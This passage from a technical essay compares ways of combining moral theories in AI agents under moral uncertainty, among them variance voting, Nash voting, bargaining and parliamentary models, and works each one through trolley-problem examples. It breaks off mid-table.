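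In their counterexample, Sophie has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore should not lie, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 percent.

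Rescaling by range fails here because it ignores how each theory scores the options between its best and worst. The absolutist theory puts nearly all options at one end or the other, while bounded utilitarianism puts most of them near the middle. If one theory scores half of a hundred options at 0 and half at 1, and another scores 98 at 0, one at 1 and one at −1, equalizing their variances gives the second theory a range about seven times as wide as the first's. Sophie's example doesn't specify how the two theories score all the other options, so we can't tell whether such a correction would be large enough for her to lie.

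Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments. The first is geometric. With two options, each theory can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its scores for those options. Theories that are indifferent between the options lie on the diagonal and have no influence on the choice, so a theory's distance from the diagonal can measure its influence. A theory with scores of −4 and 1 is about 3.5 units away, and one with scores of 3 and 4 is about 0.7. For any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), so theories at equal distances have equal variance. Other definitions of distance would equalize the range or the average distance from the median, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that ordinary straight-line distance isn't obviously the right one.

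The second argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that a single vote decides an election. The analogue for a theory is how much we should expect the chosen option to improve, according to that theory, if we give the theory a tiny amount of extra credence before knowing how the rest is divided. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that, if each theory's normalized scores are also used to measure the improvement, the expected improvement is the same for every theory exactly when the scores' variances are equal. Counting only the chance of changing the decision, and not the size of the improvement, leads to a different measure, the average difference between two options. They prefer to count the size because, according to utilitarianism, changing the decision matters far more when a million lives are at stake than when the issue is a pinprick.

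Each argument depends on a choice that someone could reasonably make differently. But variance is the only measure that both arguments support, which is a fair reason to prefer it if theories should have equal influence.

That premise is open to doubt, because we owe fairness to people, and it is not clear how anyone could be unfair to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, perhaps it should have little influence on that decision. MacAskill and colleagues accept this where there is a fact about how the theories' scores compare. They defend equal influence only for theories with no common scale, where nobody can say that one theory generally has more at stake than another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that equal influence can also limit the influence of fanatical theories. For example, someone might have 0.0001 percent credence in a theory that forbids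 lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. On the most natural common scale, that theory would decide almost every question about lying.

Variance also depends on how we count the options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. When they split one option into two versions with no morally relevant difference, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal influence. They solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two versions together count as much as the original did. Ecoffet and Lehman's formula has no such sizes. Their agents always have four moves, and the formula counts each move equally, so a result that two moves produce counts twice. The thresholds for the grid agents will therefore differ somewhat from those in a calculation that counts each outcome once.

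### Which decisions the variance covers

Suppose σ is calculated separately for each decision, using only the available options. In the classic trolley problem, utilitarianism's two scores, −1 and −X, are each (X − 1)/2 away from their mean, so σ is also (X − 1)/2. Utilitarianism's votes are therefore +1 and −1 whether two people or two million are on the track. Deontology's votes are −1 and +1, so the theory with more credence always wins.

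The agent then has no stakes sensitivity, the property that a theory's influence grows when more is at stake for it. Variance voting has this property because it averages the variance over many states. If every decision is a classic trolley problem and X is spread evenly between 1 and 10, σ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. Deontology's vote for doing nothing is always 1, but utilitarianism's vote for switching now depends on X.

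| People on the main track | Utilitarianism's vote for switching | Credence in utilitarianism needed to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.37 |

Ecoffet and Lehman found the same trend in training. The more people were on the track, the less credence in utilitarianism their agent needed before it switched.

In the double trolley problem, the choice of σ also affects when the agent compromises. The next table gives the credences in utilitarianism at which the agent would switch.

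| People on the main track | σ from this decision only | σ averaged over X from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 to 0.59 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.23 to 0.88 | 0.14 to 0.80 |

When σ is averaged, adding people to the track makes doing nothing harder to justify, so the lower limit falls. The upper limit stays at 0.80 because it separates switching from pushing, which differ by one death for utilitarianism regardless of X. When σ comes from the single decision, the upper limit moves too. An agent with 0.7 credence in utilitarianism pushes the man if three people are on the track but switches if ten are, although the comparison between pushing and switching hasn't changed. The lower limit barely changes at very high stakes, falling from 0.23 with ten people on the track to about 0.22 with a million.

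Philosophers call a normalization narrow if it uses only the options in the current decision and broad if it covers all the decisions the agent might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad kind, mainly because a theory should be able to treat some decisions as more important than others. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. They also prove that narrow methods can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

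MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow normalization, even though MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both works. Their main practical reason is that a person can survey the options in front of them but has no idea how those compare with every conceivable option. They also reply that if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about whether a decision has higher stakes for one than for the other, so narrow normalization leaves nothing out.

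The practical problem is smaller for a machine trained in simulation, because the training program supplies a set of decisions to average over. Ecoffet and Lehman use the states that the agent can encounter under its own policy, which is broad in spirit but covers only the simulated world. The result therefore depends on the designer's choice of training scenarios. In the classic trolley example, an agent facing five people on the track switches once its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 0.57. If X had ranged from 1 to 100 in training, utilitarianism's σ would be eleven times as large, and the agent would need a credence of about 0.93 to switch in the same situation. The units of the scores no longer matter, but the mix of training scenarios has a similar effect.

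σ also depends on the agent's own behavior, because credences affect what the agent does and therefore which states it visits. To handle this, Ecoffet and Lehman train a second network to predict each theory's variance from the credences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would avoid the feedback by fixing the probabilities of different decisions in advance, so that the comparison between theories doesn't shift as the agent acts and learns. They warn that otherwise an agent might choose an option knowing that it would regret the choice once the normalization changed.

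### An option that no theory favors

Under variance voting, but not under reward averaging, adding an option that the agent would never choose can change which of the other options it chooses. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate this flaw, called menu dependence, with the "doomsday" version of the trolley problem.

| | Switch the trolley | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
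| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank doomsday last, and the trained agents never chose it. But including it as an option changed the agents' choice from switching to doing nothing for many combinations of credence and X.

We can see why by treating the problem as a single decision with five people on the track. Without doomsday, each theory has two options and votes plus or minus 1, so the agent switches when its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. With doomsday, utilitarianism's scores are −1, −5 and −300, and its σ rises from 2 to about 140, while deontology's σ rises only from 0.5 to about 4.5. The gap between each theory's votes for switching and doing nothing falls from 2 to 0.03 for utilitarianism and 0.22 for deontology. Utilitarianism then needs almost eight times as much credence as deontology to win, so the threshold for switching rises from 0.5 to about 0.89.

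Ecoffet and Lehman describe this as both theories using up voting power against doomsday, with utilitarianism using more. The four-death difference between switching and doing nothing matters as much to a utilitarian as before, but it is now a tiny part of the total spread.

Averaging σ over different values of X doesn't solve the problem if doomsday is available in every episode. The threshold still rises from 0.57 to 0.89 with five people on the track, and from 0.37 to 0.78 with ten.

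The same thing can happen to a compromise. Suppose we add doomsday, with the same scores, to the double trolley problem from the earlier example, with ten people on the track. The agent previously switched when its credence in utilitarianism was between 0.23 and 0.88. Now it switches only between about 0.80 and 0.99, and at equal credences it does nothing. An observer who saw only its choices might conclude that its designer had become more of a deontologist.

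Menu dependence can arise without large numbers. MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager, Jason, who is choosing among three job applicants. He has 30 percent credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30 percent in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40 percent in one that ranks them C, A, B. They use the case to test the Borda rule, a voting method based only on rankings. Variance voting applied to that decision alone gives the same results if each theory spaces the applicants evenly. Both methods pick C. If A then withdraws, the choice changes from C to B, because the two theories that prefer B to C have a combined credence of 60 percent.

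MacAskill and colleagues don't think this rules out narrow normalization. Menu dependence is objectionable in elections partly because it encourages people to misreport their preferences, but theories aren't agents, and a decision-maker who misstates what a theory implies deceives only herself. Still, they are unsure how serious the problem is, and they say it could reasonably lead someone to choose a broad method instead.

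Their reply is more persuasive in Jason's case than in the doomsday agent's. Jason's theories form a cycle, with majorities of his credence supporting A over B, B over C and C over A, so whichever option he chooses, a majority supports another over it. The doomsday agent faces no such conflict about the extra option, and that option's presence doesn't seem to be a reason to let more people die.

### Removing dominated options

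Both theories rank doomsday last, so a program could delete it as a dominated option before calculating the variances. In this example, that restores the original choice. Ecoffet and Lehman think deleting it isn't a general solution, because adding a theory that favors doomsday, even with very little credence, would make the option undominated, and the program would no longer delete it.

Suppose the agent has 1 percent credence in such a theory, which is indifferent between switching and doing nothing. The program can no longer delete doomsday. The new theory has far too little credence to get doomsday chosen, but with doomsday still among the options, utilitarianism again needs almost eight times as much credence as deontology for the agent to switch. A theory that the designer considers almost certainly false has therefore changed the choice between two options it ranks equally.

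One could also calculate the variance only over actions the agent actually takes, an option Ecoffet and Lehman leave to future work. It isn't obvious how this would work for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, because a single score has no variance.

They suspect that a complete repair may be impossible because of Arrow's theorem, from voting theory. One of its conditions is that if every voter prefers one option to another, the other doesn't win. Another is that adding an option never changes the winner from one existing option to another. By the theorem, a voting rule that doesn't use chance can meet both conditions only if it always follows a single predetermined voter. Variance voting meets the first condition but not the second. Reward averaging meets both without following a single voter because it treats the numbers on different theories' scales as comparable,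 but variance voting is meant for cases where they aren't.

Fixing σ in advance, from a large set of decisions, avoids the conflict in a similar way. Variance voting then becomes a sum with constant weights, and adding an option to one decision can't reverse the agent's choice between the other options. But extreme options still affect the weights. Suppose the classic trolley decisions again have X spread evenly from 1 to 10, and doomsday is available in one decision in a thousand. Because variance squares distances, this raises the credence in utilitarianism needed to switch for five people from 0.57 to 0.71, and the higher threshold applies to the other 999 decisions too.

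## Nash voting: theories that spend a budget of votes

Unlike variance voting, Nash voting does not require a theory's votes to match its real preferences. Ecoffet and Lehman turn each theory into a separate learner that can cast any votes within a budget, and they train the learners against one another. Training aims to reach a Nash equilibrium, which gives the method its name. In this state, no learner can do better by changing only its own behavior.

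### Casting and paying for votes

Every learner starts an episode with the same budget. A learner's reward is the total choiceworthiness that its own theory assigns to the agent's actions. Each time step has four stages.

1. Each learner gives every action a number, positive to support it and negative to oppose it.
2. The program subtracts the cost of those votes from the learner's budget. In the main experiments the cost is the votes' absolute size, so a vote of −2 costs 2.
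3. If the votes cost more than the learner has left, the program shrinks them to fit. The learner then has nothing to spend for the rest of the episode.
4. The program multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory and adds them up, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

In their slides, Ecoffet and Lehman work through one such step.

| | Budget before | Vote on doing nothing | Vote on switching | Cost | Budget after |
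|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (credence 20%) | 3.5 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Theory 2 (credence 80%) | 2.1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Total, weighted by credence | | −0.2 | 0.4 | | |

Theory 1's learner spends twice as many votes as theory 2's, but its votes count for a quarter as much, so the agent switches. Theory 1's learner now has almost no votes left for later decisions.

The cost of a vote can also be quadratic, equal to the vote's square. Theory 1's votes would then cost 5, more than its budget of 3.5, so the program would shrink them to about 0.84 and −1.67. With quadratic costs, a learner uses less of its budget if it spreads its votes out. To widen the gap between two actions by 2 points, it can put a vote of 2 on one action, which costs 4, or a vote of 1 for one action and 1 against the other, which costs 2 in total. With absolute costs, both ways cost 2.

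Ecoffet and Lehman used absolute costs for their main results because training was much more stable, though they note that economists who design voting rules generally prefer quadratic costs.

### The larger credence wins

In the classic trolley problem, the theory with more credence determined the agent's action regardless of how many people were on the track. An agent with 49 percent credence in utilitarianism would let ten people die, while one with 51 percent would switch even if that made almost no difference to the total harm. Ecoffet and Lehman call this stakes insensitivity and consider it a flaw.

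Nash voting leaves learners free to exaggerate their preferences. Nothing comes after the trolley decision, so unspent votes are worthless, and a learner that slightly prefers an action has the same reason to spend its whole budget on it as one that strongly prefers it. The votes therefore don't reflect how strong each learner's preference is.

Exaggeration of this kind is strategic voting, which requires only knowledge of the rules. Tactical voting also uses knowledge of the other voters, which learners can acquire by training against each other. Suppose utilitarianism has 60 percent credence and its learner can predict how the deontological learner will vote. With absolute costs, the utilitarian learner can cancel those votes exactly by casting opposite votes two thirds as large. This uses two thirds as much budget as the deontological learner used, leaving the rest of the utilitarian budget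 for its favorite action. As long as its predictions are right, the utilitarian learner can repeat this at every step and always get its favorite action.

In the double trolley problem, with five people on the track and equal credences, an agent using either reward averaging or variance voting compromises by switching the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman found that an agent using Nash voting pushed the man or did nothing, depending on the credences. It switched the trolley only in small artifacts where those two regions of the map met.

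### Training against an unknown opponent

To test whether tactical voting was responsible, Ecoffet and Lehman made each learner's opponent unpredictable. In each training episode, they randomly assigned each learner to utilitarianism, ordinary deontology or an "altered deontology" that scored pushing at −1, switching at −4 and doing nothing at 0. The altered theory, which nobody holds, reverses ordinary deontology's scores for the two harmful acts and was included only to make opponents unpredictable. In testing, utilitarianism always faced ordinary deontology, and the agent sometimes switched.

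They conclude that tactical voting is part of the reason Nash voting fails to compromise. It can hardly be the whole reason, because in a single vote with absolute costs, a majority learner can win without predicting anything by putting its entire budget on its favorite, which its rival cannot match. Prediction matters in the grid world because the learners vote at every time step and have to decide when to spend their votes. A learner that guesses wrong can run short of votes at the step that matters, so even a majority learner may miss its first choice.

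This way of getting compromise is fragile because it depends on keeping the learners without information about each other, even though the designer knows which theories the agent has. Variance voting uses that knowledge to prevent insincere voting altogether.

### Two decisions in one episode

The stakes of a decision begin to affect how learners vote when they have later decisions to save votes for. Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems into the same episode and found that learners saved votes when little was at stake so they could spend more on an important decision later. The effect grew with the number of decisions still to come and disappeared at the last one.

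Suppose deontology has 60 percent credence and utilitarianism 40 percent, and the second trolley problem has far more people on the track than the first. Switching is equally bad under deontology in both problems, so the deontological learner spends half its budget on each, and each half is worth 0.3 after weighting. The utilitarian learner would lose a single trolley problem with these credences, but here it wins the second problem by saving its whole budget for it, where its votes are worth 0.4.

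The deontological learner can respond by moving 70 percent of its budget to the second problem, where its votes would be worth 0.42. That leaves only 0.18 for the first, which the utilitarian learner can now beat with less than half of its own budget. To be safe on both problems, the deontological learner would need votes worth more than 0.4 on each, or more than 0.8 in total, but it has only 0.6. It can still beat any fixed plan of its rival's once it learns the plan. Each learner therefore always has a reason to change, and training can cycle.

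### Instability

Circling of this kind may explain why Nash voting was so hard to train. Ecoffet and Lehman publish twenty maps from different points in each unstable run. With absolute costs, the boundaries kept moving in the two-problem episodes, against unknown opponents, and in the guard problem. When two double trolley problems were put into one episode, the results never settled, and Ecoffet and Lehman say it is unclear whether a stable equilibrium exists. Variance voting was unstable only in the guard problem, where it hovered around an equilibrium, and they think better training settings might fix this.

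Quadratic costs gave the same results in the classic problem, the two-problem episodes and the doomsday problem. But in the double trolley problem, the agent switched when the credences were nearly equal. Ecoffet and Lehman attribute this to unstable training, partly because the same cost rule led the agent to tell the guard a pointless lie, which is a dominated outcome.

They may be right, but some compromise near the boundary would not be surprising. In a single vote among three actions with quadratic costs, a learner can guarantee that its favorite action wins against every opponent only if its theory's credence is above about 54 percent. Between 50 and 54 percent, the votes it needs to win depend on how its rival votes.

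### Doomsday, bad equilibria and drained budgets

Under Nash voting, adding the doomsday option did not change the agent's choice, so the method did better than variance voting on the doomsday problem. Tactical voting explains this too, because learners have no reason to spend votes against an action that none of them will support. Even a third theory that favored doomsday could add very little to that option's vote total if the agent had only 1 percent credence in the theory.

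Ecoffet and Lehman speculate that Nash voting avoids menu dependence in general but can choose actions that every theory likes less than some alternative. They offer no proof, but an example illustrates the second claim. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and all three learners spend their whole budgets on an action that every theory ranks last. This is an equilibrium because no learner can improve its result by changing only its own votes, since the other two would still outvote it. Training would be unlikely to end up there, since the learners also try out other votes.

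A more plausible danger is that a learner might steer the agent into situations that matter greatly to a rival theory, to make the rival's learner spend its budget. Suppose deontology has 55 percent credence and utilitarianism 45 percent, with a trolley decision still to come. The utilitarian learner first votes for a route that will give the agent a chance to tell a serious lie. The lie doesn't matter under utilitarianism, but the deontological learner has to spend votes to prevent it. If that takes more than about 18 percent of its budget and the utilitarian learner has spent almost nothing, the utilitarian learner will win the trolley decision.

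Ecoffet and Lehman call such outcomes anti-compromises. They raise the concern but don't test it, and learners in their grid worlds have little opportunity for such maneuvers. They suggest that methods for encouraging cooperation among separate AI agents might help.

### Drawing a theory at random

Drawing one theory by lottery, with each theory's odds set by its credence, removes competition between learners. Voting theorists call this method Random Dictator. It can never select a middle option, as in the 0/99/100 case. Ecoffet and Lehman mention a method by Sewell and colleagues that uses chance and can still compromise, but they object more generally to leaving moral choices to chance.

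| | Theory 1 (credence 39.9%) | Theory 2 (credence 60%) | Theory 3 (credence 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| D | −1,000 | −10,000 | 100 |

Action D is a "doomsday button". For example, it might shut down the entire internet forever, and theory 3 might oppose all technology. A random draw selects the button one time in a thousand. If the agent draws again at every step, the chance that it has pressed the button is about 63 percent after a thousand steps and over 99 percent after five thousand.

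The agent could draw a theory once, before deployment, and follow it from then on. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in practice. Many teams would deploy many agents, each with its own draw, and designers would have to draw again every time they revised the credences.

### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties negotiating a deal. Their rule, the Nash bargaining solution, shares little with Nash voting except the mathematician's name. It selects the option with the largest value of

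(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

where uᵢ is theory i's score for the option, pᵢ is the credence in the theory, and dᵢ is the theory's score for the "disagreement point", the result if the parties fail to agree. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same amount, so the theories don't need a common scale.

When people bargain, there is usually a definite outcome if talks fail. Bargaining between theories has no such outcome, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several substitutes, including each theory's worst available score, the average result of a random draw, and doing nothing. The calculations below use the worst available score.

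In one example, two options each score 1 on a different theory and 0 on the other, and a third option scores 0.7 on both. The third option wins whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. More generally, suppose each theory gives its own favorite a score of 1 and the other theory's favorite a score of 0, its lowest. A middle option that scores f₁ on theory 1 and f₂ on theory 2 then wins when the credence in theory 1 is between 1 − f₂ and f₁. In the double trolley problem with five people on the track, the agent would switch when its credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75, the same range as under reward averaging. With ten people, the range is 0.25 to 0.89, close to the result of variance voting applied to that decision alone.

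With two options and two opposed theories, each option is worst under one of the theories, so both have a Nash product of zero. If the agent may use lotteries, the rule recommends choosing each option with a probability equal to the credence in the theory that favors it. In the classic trolley problem, the number of people on the track would then make no difference to the recommendation.

The rule's compromises are less attractive than they look, because it can rate a lottery as highly as a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who is unsure whether to give his charity budget to fighting poverty or to animal welfare. If each theory's score rises in proportion to the money spent on its cause, the rule favors dividing the budget in proportion to his credence in each theory. But it gives the same rating to a coin toss, weighted the same way, that sends everything to one cause.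 People drawn to splitting the money would probably not be equally happy with the coin toss.

The rule's recommendations also depend on how the designer groups decisions. In another of their examples, Jenny has equal credence in two theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a fund either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people.

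| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the two choices as a single decision, the rule selects the option that scores 9 on both theories. If she treats them separately, it selects a fair coin toss for each, which gives both theories an average of 0. A weighted sum of these scores would select the 9-and-9 option either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, because of this problem and the one about lotteries.

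Extreme options cause problems here too, because they can move the disagreement point. Suppose the double trolley problem has ten people on the track and the credences are equal. Adding the doomsday option, with the same scores as before, changes the bargaining choice from switching to doing nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring dominated options when setting the disagreement point, which would restore the original choice.

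That doesn't help with the doomsday button, because theory 3 ranks it first, so no other option dominates it. Theory 3 gains nothing from A, B or C, so the product is zero for any plan with no chance of D. If lotteries are available, an agent following the rule therefore presses the button with a probability of 0.1 percent, the same as under the random draw.

### A parliament of delegates

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates first negotiate, and can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting.

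Without the negotiation, this would be a random draw of a theory. But every delegate could lose the lottery, so even those in the majority have a reason to make deals. In the double trolley problem with five people on the track and equal credences, a lottery between pushing and doing nothing would give each side half of what it could gain. Switching gives each side three quarters, so both do better if everyone votes to switch. In general, such a deal benefits both theories in exactly the range of credences where the bargaining rule selects the middle option.

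Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery would decide the outcome. The option with the most votes then wins, because a real lottery might pick one with almost no support. Real politicians would realize there was no lottery, but the designer of an imaginary parliament can stipulate that the delegates never find out.

The change can make compromise more common. Suppose utilitarianism has 80 of 100 delegates in the same trolley problem. All 20 deontologists and 40 of the utilitarians could agree to vote for switching, while the other 40 utilitarians vote for pushing. In a lottery, this agreement would raise the utilitarians' average from 80 to 85 percent of their possible gain and the deontologists' from 20 to 45 percent. Switching then wins outright with 60 votes, whereas an agent that averaged rewards using the original scores would push the man.

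Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that a weighted sum never selects, but this depends on the delegates' attitude to risk. If the two sides are equal and a middle option gives each only 40 percent of its possible gain, delegates who care only about averages will prefer the lottery, which gives each side 50 percent on average. Only risk-averse delegates would vote for the compromise.

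Newberry and Ord's main example has no scores. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10 percent that all animals' welfare does, and 20 percent in a rule against eating pork. The theory with the most credence favors the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to agree on the curry, because none of them objects to it strongly. This is a plausible judgment about how the delegates would bargain, but a programmer would have to replace it with explicit rules. The curry is also not a compromise action in the strict sense, because the theory that counts all animals ranks it first.

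They concede that their parliament can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A when three equal groups of delegates rank the options in a cycle. If the parliament takes up decisions one at a time, it can also choose a series of actions that is worse than another series according to every theory. Combining all of an agent's decisions into one would remove this problem, but then nobody could work out what the parliament would decide.

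### Comparing the rules

Ecoffet and Lehman's slides include a summary table in which Nash voting fails on compromise and stakes sensitivity but avoids menu dependence. Variance voting satisfies the first two criteria but is menu dependent. The table below adds the other rules and the relevant conditions.

| Rule | Can it choose an action that no theory ranks first? | Does a theory's influence grow with its stakes? | Can an option that is never chosen change the choice? |
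|---|---|---|---|
| Reward averaging | Yes | Yes | No |
| Variance voting, spread averaged over many decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the designer fixes the spread in advance |
| Variance voting, spread from one decision | Yes | Not with two options, partly with more | Yes |
| Nash voting | Rarely, mainly after training against unknown opponents | Only while later decisions remain | Not in the doomsday test, but there is no general proof |
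| Random draw of a theory | No | No | No |
| Nash bargaining | Yes | Not with two options, partly with more | Yes, if the option moves the disagreement point |
| Parliament with proportional chances | Yes, through deals | Partly, when delegates can trade votes across decisions | Yes, when rankings form a cycle |

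## Compromise across a sequence of decisions

An agent can make a defensible choice at every step and still end up with a result that every value system ranks below another it could have reached. Sometimes this happens because the Q-values rest on a wrong prediction of the agent's later behavior. It can also happen when the predictions are accurate, if the rate at which the agent trades the value systems off changes over time.

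### A lie with no purpose

In the guard trolley problem, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man in front of the trolley. The lie itself doesn't matter under utilitarianism, but under deontology it is wrong, though much less wrong than pushing. Depending on its credences in the two theories and the number of people on the track, the agent might reasonably either do nothing or lie and then push. It should never lie and then fail to push. Doing nothing dominates that option because the trolley hits the same people without the agent having lied.

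Ecoffet and Lehman found that agents trained with ordinary Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, often did this. To see why, suppose there are five people on the track, deontology scores the lie at −0.5 and pushing at −4, and the agent weights each theory's scores by its credence in that theory and adds them up.

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |
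| Lie, then don't push | −5 | −0.5 |
| Lie, then push | −1 | −4.5 |

Q-learning estimates the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best action available next. When each theory has its own Q-values, "best" means best according to that theory. Utilitarianism's Q-value for lying is therefore −1, on the assumption that the agent will then push, and deontology's is −0.5, on the incompatible assumption that it won't.

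With 40 percent credence in utilitarianism, lying totals −0.7 and doing nothing totals −2, so the agent lies. At the next step, pushing totals −2.8 and not pushing totals −2, so it doesn't push. The agent makes the same two choices at any credence in utilitarianism between about 11 and 50 percent. Researchers call this error the illusion of control, because each theory's forecast is made as if that theory alone would determine the next action.

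### Learning from what the agent will do

The remedy goes back to *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), which builds an agent out of simpler subagents, each with its own reward function. Every subagent reports a Q-value for each action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. The paper shows that the agent behaves optimally if the subagents learn by Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning. Both methods move each Q-value toward a target during training, and they differ in one term of that target.

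- Q-learning: reward now + γ × value system i's highest Q-value at the next state
- Sarsa: reward now + γ × value system i's Q-value for the action the combined agent takes at the next state

In the example, an agent with 40 percent credence in utilitarianism won't push after lying. Sarsa therefore lowers utilitarianism's Q-value for lying to −5, the same as for doing nothing. Lying now totals −2.3, compared with −2 for doing nothing, so the agent doesn't lie to the guard. With credence in utilitarianism above about 53 percent, it would lie and then push.

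When the weights are constant, adding up Q-values learned this way is equivalent to training a single agent on the weighted sum of the rewards. Methods other than Sarsa can also give this equivalence. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a robot that uses a form of Q-learning with a separate network for each part of its reward. All the networks learn from the same next action, the one with the highest summed value, rather than each learning from the action with the highest value in its own estimates.

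Ecoffet and Lehman combined Sarsa with variance voting. Over the course of training, they reduced the agent's rate of random actions from 10 percent to zero, which matters because Sarsa learns from whatever the agent does, including its random moves. The pointless lie then disappeared except in rare cases near the boundary between doing nothing and pushing. Nash voting gave a similar result.

They blame these remaining lies on imperfect training. Close to the boundary, the agent's votes have to be very precise. In the example above, utilitarianism's correct Q-value for lying jumps from −5 to −1 when its credence passes 0.5, because the agent starts to push at that point. A neural network tends to smooth out such a jump. If utilitarianism's network estimated the value at −4 when the credence was 0.48, while deontology's network was accurate, the agent would lie and then not push.

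### Waiting forever

A similar forecasting error can keep an agent from doing anything. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls a state an "attractor" if the agent stays there because each value system's forecast assumes the agent will serve that system next.

Suppose a robot can fetch a parcel worth 10 points under one value system, fetch a different parcel worth 10 under another, or wait. Fetching either parcel ends the task. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, waiting one step and then fetching the parcel a value system favors is worth 9 under that system, so Q-learning gives waiting a total of 18 and fetching either parcel a total of 10. The robot waits, faces the same totals at the next step, and waits again. It never earns any points under either value system, although fetching either parcel would have been better under one and no worse under the other.

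For parcels worth r₁ and r₂, the robot waits forever if γ exceeds both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). With equal rewards, any γ above 0.5 is enough. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes Sarsa-style updates as the remedy for both attractors and the illusion of control. Removing only the attractors would not be enough, since *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent with such forecasts can behave suboptimally even without attractors.

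### Two compromises that leave both sides worse off

Accurate forecasts don't help if the agent changes the value systems' relative weights between decisions. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to value systems A and B and faces two decisions, the second a mirror image of the first.

| | Decision 1: A | Decision 1: B | Decision 2: A | Decision 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
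| Middle option | 60 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Last option | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the agent rescales the scores separately for each decision, so that each value system's scores run from 0 to 1, the middle option gets 0.6 from each system. Its total of 1.2 beats the other two options, which total 1 each. Rescaling each decision to equal variance gives the same choice. The agent therefore takes the middle option twice, and each value system gets 66 points overall. If it had taken the first option both times, each would have got 100.

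Neither choice is a mistake when considered alone, because in each decision no other option is at least as good for both value systems. But the agent trades points at different rates in the two decisions. In decision 1, it gives up 40 of A's points to gain 6 of B's, and in decision 2 it gives up 40 of B's points to gain 6 of A's, so each value system loses 34 points overall.

Rescaling over the two decisions together avoids this. A and B then have the same overall spread, so at equal credence the agent can add their original scores, and it chooses the first option both times. It makes the same choices for any credence in A between about 0.13 and 0.87. More generally, if the weights stay the same and the agent maximizes the weighted total over the whole sequence, no other sequence of choices can be better for one value system and at least as good for the other. The proof is the same as for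 single actions, with total scores over the sequence in place of scores for one action.

Compromise can still be the best policy. With stakes of 100 and 10, if the middle option gave each value system 95 percent of its possible gain in each decision, taking it twice would be worth 104.5 points to each, and rescaling over both decisions together would select it. The middle option beats the trade if it provides more than about 91 percent of the possible gain.

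This counts against narrow normalization, even for theories with no common scale. We can see the waste without comparing A's stakes with B's, because decision 1 matters ten times as much as decision 2 on A's own scores, and the reverse is true on B's.

The better plan requires some knowledge of the future. If the agent expects decision 2 and it never comes, A has gained 100 points and B nothing. An observer might also misjudge the plan, because each step is one value system's first choice and the compromise is visible only in the whole sequence. Budgets that carry over between steps, as in Nash voting, encourage such trades without requiring anyone to rescale the scores.

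### Following the favored theory each time

Refusing to compromise can also produce a plan that every theory ranks lower than an alternative. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) examines the rule that a person should do whatever the theory they have the most credence in recommends. In its example, an agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to learn of an argument that will favor one of them. Which theory the argument favors also determines which choice the agent will face.

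| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
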